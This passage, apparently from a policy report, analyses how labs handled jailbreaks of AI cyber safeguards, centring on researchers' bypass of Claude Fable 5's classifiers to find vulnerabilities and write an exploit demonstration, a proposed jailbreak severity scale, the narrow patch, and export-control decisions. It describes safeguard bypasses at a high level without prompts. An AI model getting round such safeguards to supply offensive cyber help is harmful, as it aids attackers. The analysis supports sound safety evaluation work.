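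Administration officials described something much worse, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and that Anthropic hadn't taken their concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* takes a middle position, calling the abilities "dual-use" and saying the model wasn't supposed to provide them.

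Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's researchers may have tried it only on software with fairly simple flaws that any competent model would have found. The more important test would use software whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. If the technique got Fable 5 to find those, the officials were right to worry, however ordinary the original examples were. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it doesn't describe such a test.

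The exploit demonstration also doesn't fit well with "routine defensive work". In early July, after Fable 5 had returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't stop. It classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, and put developing exploits in a higher-risk category that it says it expects to block. By that list, the safeguards let through one thing they were supposed to stop. Anthropic can still reply that the failure did no harm, since every other model it tested would have written the same code.

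So the finding could be both a failure of the safeguard and a minor one. The discussion on 12 June would have been easier if the two sides had agreed beforehand which behaviours counted as failures and how to rate their severity.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners that include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the bypass. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported a fuller draft on 4 July that scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The last column below applies these criteria to Amazon's finding, which Anthropic hasn't publicly scored.

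| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The answers match or significantly speed up an expert's work | Zero on Anthropic's account, high on the officials' |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it found several vulnerabilities |
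| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Unclear, though Anthropic describes a fairly simple request |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Low if only Amazon knew it, higher if other people would think of it |

The four scores add up to a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a finding scores zero for capability gain, the process ends and the finding is rated CJS-0. Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding implies a zero for capability gain, so the other three rows of the table wouldn't affect its level.

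Someone can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because a jailbreak has no quick fix, or because it becomes more dangerous when combined with another open finding. In CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, for example, two software flaws looked useless until the team combined them with the hijacking. The rule against lowering the level gives some protection against a manager who wants to change "severe" to "minor" the night before a launch, but none against someone who chooses a low score for capability gain at the start.

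That first score also depends on what other tools attackers have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing new.

This makes sense for deciding which finding to deal with first, but it can miss the combined effect of several models. Suppose five companies release models that are equally good at hacking. Each can rate a jailbreak of its own model as harmless because attackers could use one of the other four. All five ratings could be correct even though the models together made attackers much more capable.

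The scale rates findings, so a company would still need a pass condition for fixes. It could use the rating to choose who retests a fix, provided that someone outside the company checks the comparison with weaker models. The Fable 5 dispute depended almost entirely on that comparison, and the only published version came from Anthropic.

### Whether the Fable 5 fix was a narrow patch

Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

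Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. If it answers the redirected request, the user may get much the same result as Amazon's researchers did. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the classifier is meant to withhold Fable 5's extra ability, which Opus 4.8 doesn't have. But the 99% figure then measures how often Fable 5 doesn't answer, and a reader could easily mistake it for how often an attacker gets no useful result.

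The published figure covers only the reported technique, as one would expect for a narrow patch. No figure is given for variants of it or for attacks by someone who knows how the classifier works. The fix may be broader than this evidence shows. Anthropic says the classifier now flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which suggests that it reacts to more than one wording. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh the inconvenience to programmers against the benefit.

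If the finding was as minor as Anthropic says, a narrow patch was proportionate, or perhaps more than was needed, since it gave programmers extra false alarms to stop Fable 5 from doing something that several other models would do anyway. If the officials were right that the bypass gave access to the abilities of Mythos 5, blocking one technique wasn't enough, and Anthropic would have needed to show that the safeguards held when people tried other routes to the same abilities. An outside team could have checked which description was right by running Amazon's technique on harder targets before anyone chose the fix.

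### Who accepted the Fable 5 fix

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both sets are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own statement. The reported praise covers the old safeguards as well as the new ones, so it doesn't show how much the fix added. It also doesn't show whether CAISI tried variants of Amazon's technique, how long it spent testing or what result would have counted as a failure.

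CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that had imposed the controls and would decide whether to lift them. This could have affected its judgement, because officials might have wanted the tests either to justify the original order or to give them a respectable way to end it.

Commerce relaxed the controls in two stages, first letting a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", presumably the danger of the model reaching the wrong people, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick kept the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances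 changed.

On 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. The order was withdrawn 18 days after it was issued, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick said Anthropic had "taken steps in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks (Asokan, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, 2026). He also wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

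In the passages that these outlets quote, Lutnick doesn't mention a test result or a threshold. The order of 12 June hadn't specified a failure, so it gave Anthropic no defined standard to meet. Besides the classifier, the company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, the chance to test future fixes independently, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce may have accepted the fix, the promises or both.

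This is the only one of these cases in which an outside body is known to have had the power to refuse, and it used that power before anyone had published a reason. Anthropic said at the time that it supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It also argued that almost all new releases would stop if the government made every company withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak. That seems right, given how often testers find narrow jailbreaks. But that argument wouldn't excuse a company that received a detailed finding and ignored it. The officials say Anthropic did this, and the source close to Anthropic denies it.

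### What happened after Fable 5 returned

Two months later, Anthropic relaxed some of the same restrictions. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version at the start of September, says people can use the new model to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Users of the company's coding tool could expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often in each session.

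Fable 5.1 would therefore do on request most of what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. This fits Anthropic's claim that finding vulnerabilities had always been low-risk, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because Anthropic made both judgements and customers had been complaining about false alarms. The exploit demonstration would still be off limits, and Anthropic doesn't mention whether anyone retried Amazon's technique to see if the new version would write one.

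No later bypass of the June classifier appears to have become public. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic had two outside organisations test its cyber safeguards and had a third firm, Gray Swan, run automated attacks. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or another model, Opus 5. If "critical" means the same as it does on the draft scale, this result covers only the top severity level, and testers could have found several jailbreaks at the level below.

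Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it didn't say whether the new classifier stopped the AI Security Institute's partial one, which Davies had described three weeks earlier. That would have been a useful test, because the institute had developed its attack separately from Amazon and the classifier wasn't built to block it.

### The cases side by side

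The table includes the ChatGPT Agent fix for comparison.

| | OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Monitoring, enforcement and product settings, in more than a dozen reports | Two software flaws combined with agent hijacking, about 50% of the time | Cyber safeguards, after six hours of expert work | Cyber safeguards, through a technique of disputed severity |
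| What the company changed | Product, policy enforcement and classifiers | Unspecified, within one business day | Several unspecified updates | A new classifier, at the cost of more false alarms |
| Who retested it | AI Security Institute, over repeated rounds | Nobody, as far as the public account goes | Other outside testers; the AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final version | Anthropic and, by its account, CAISI |
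| Pass condition | None published | None published | None published | None published |
| Who accepted the result | Not stated | Not stated | The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards sufficient | Commerce lifted its controls and Anthropic restored access |
| Main unknown | How much effort a universal attack took at the start and at the end | Whether the hijacking still works | Whether the final version stops the six-hour jailbreak | Whether the technique, or a variant, reaches abilities that only Mythos 5 has |
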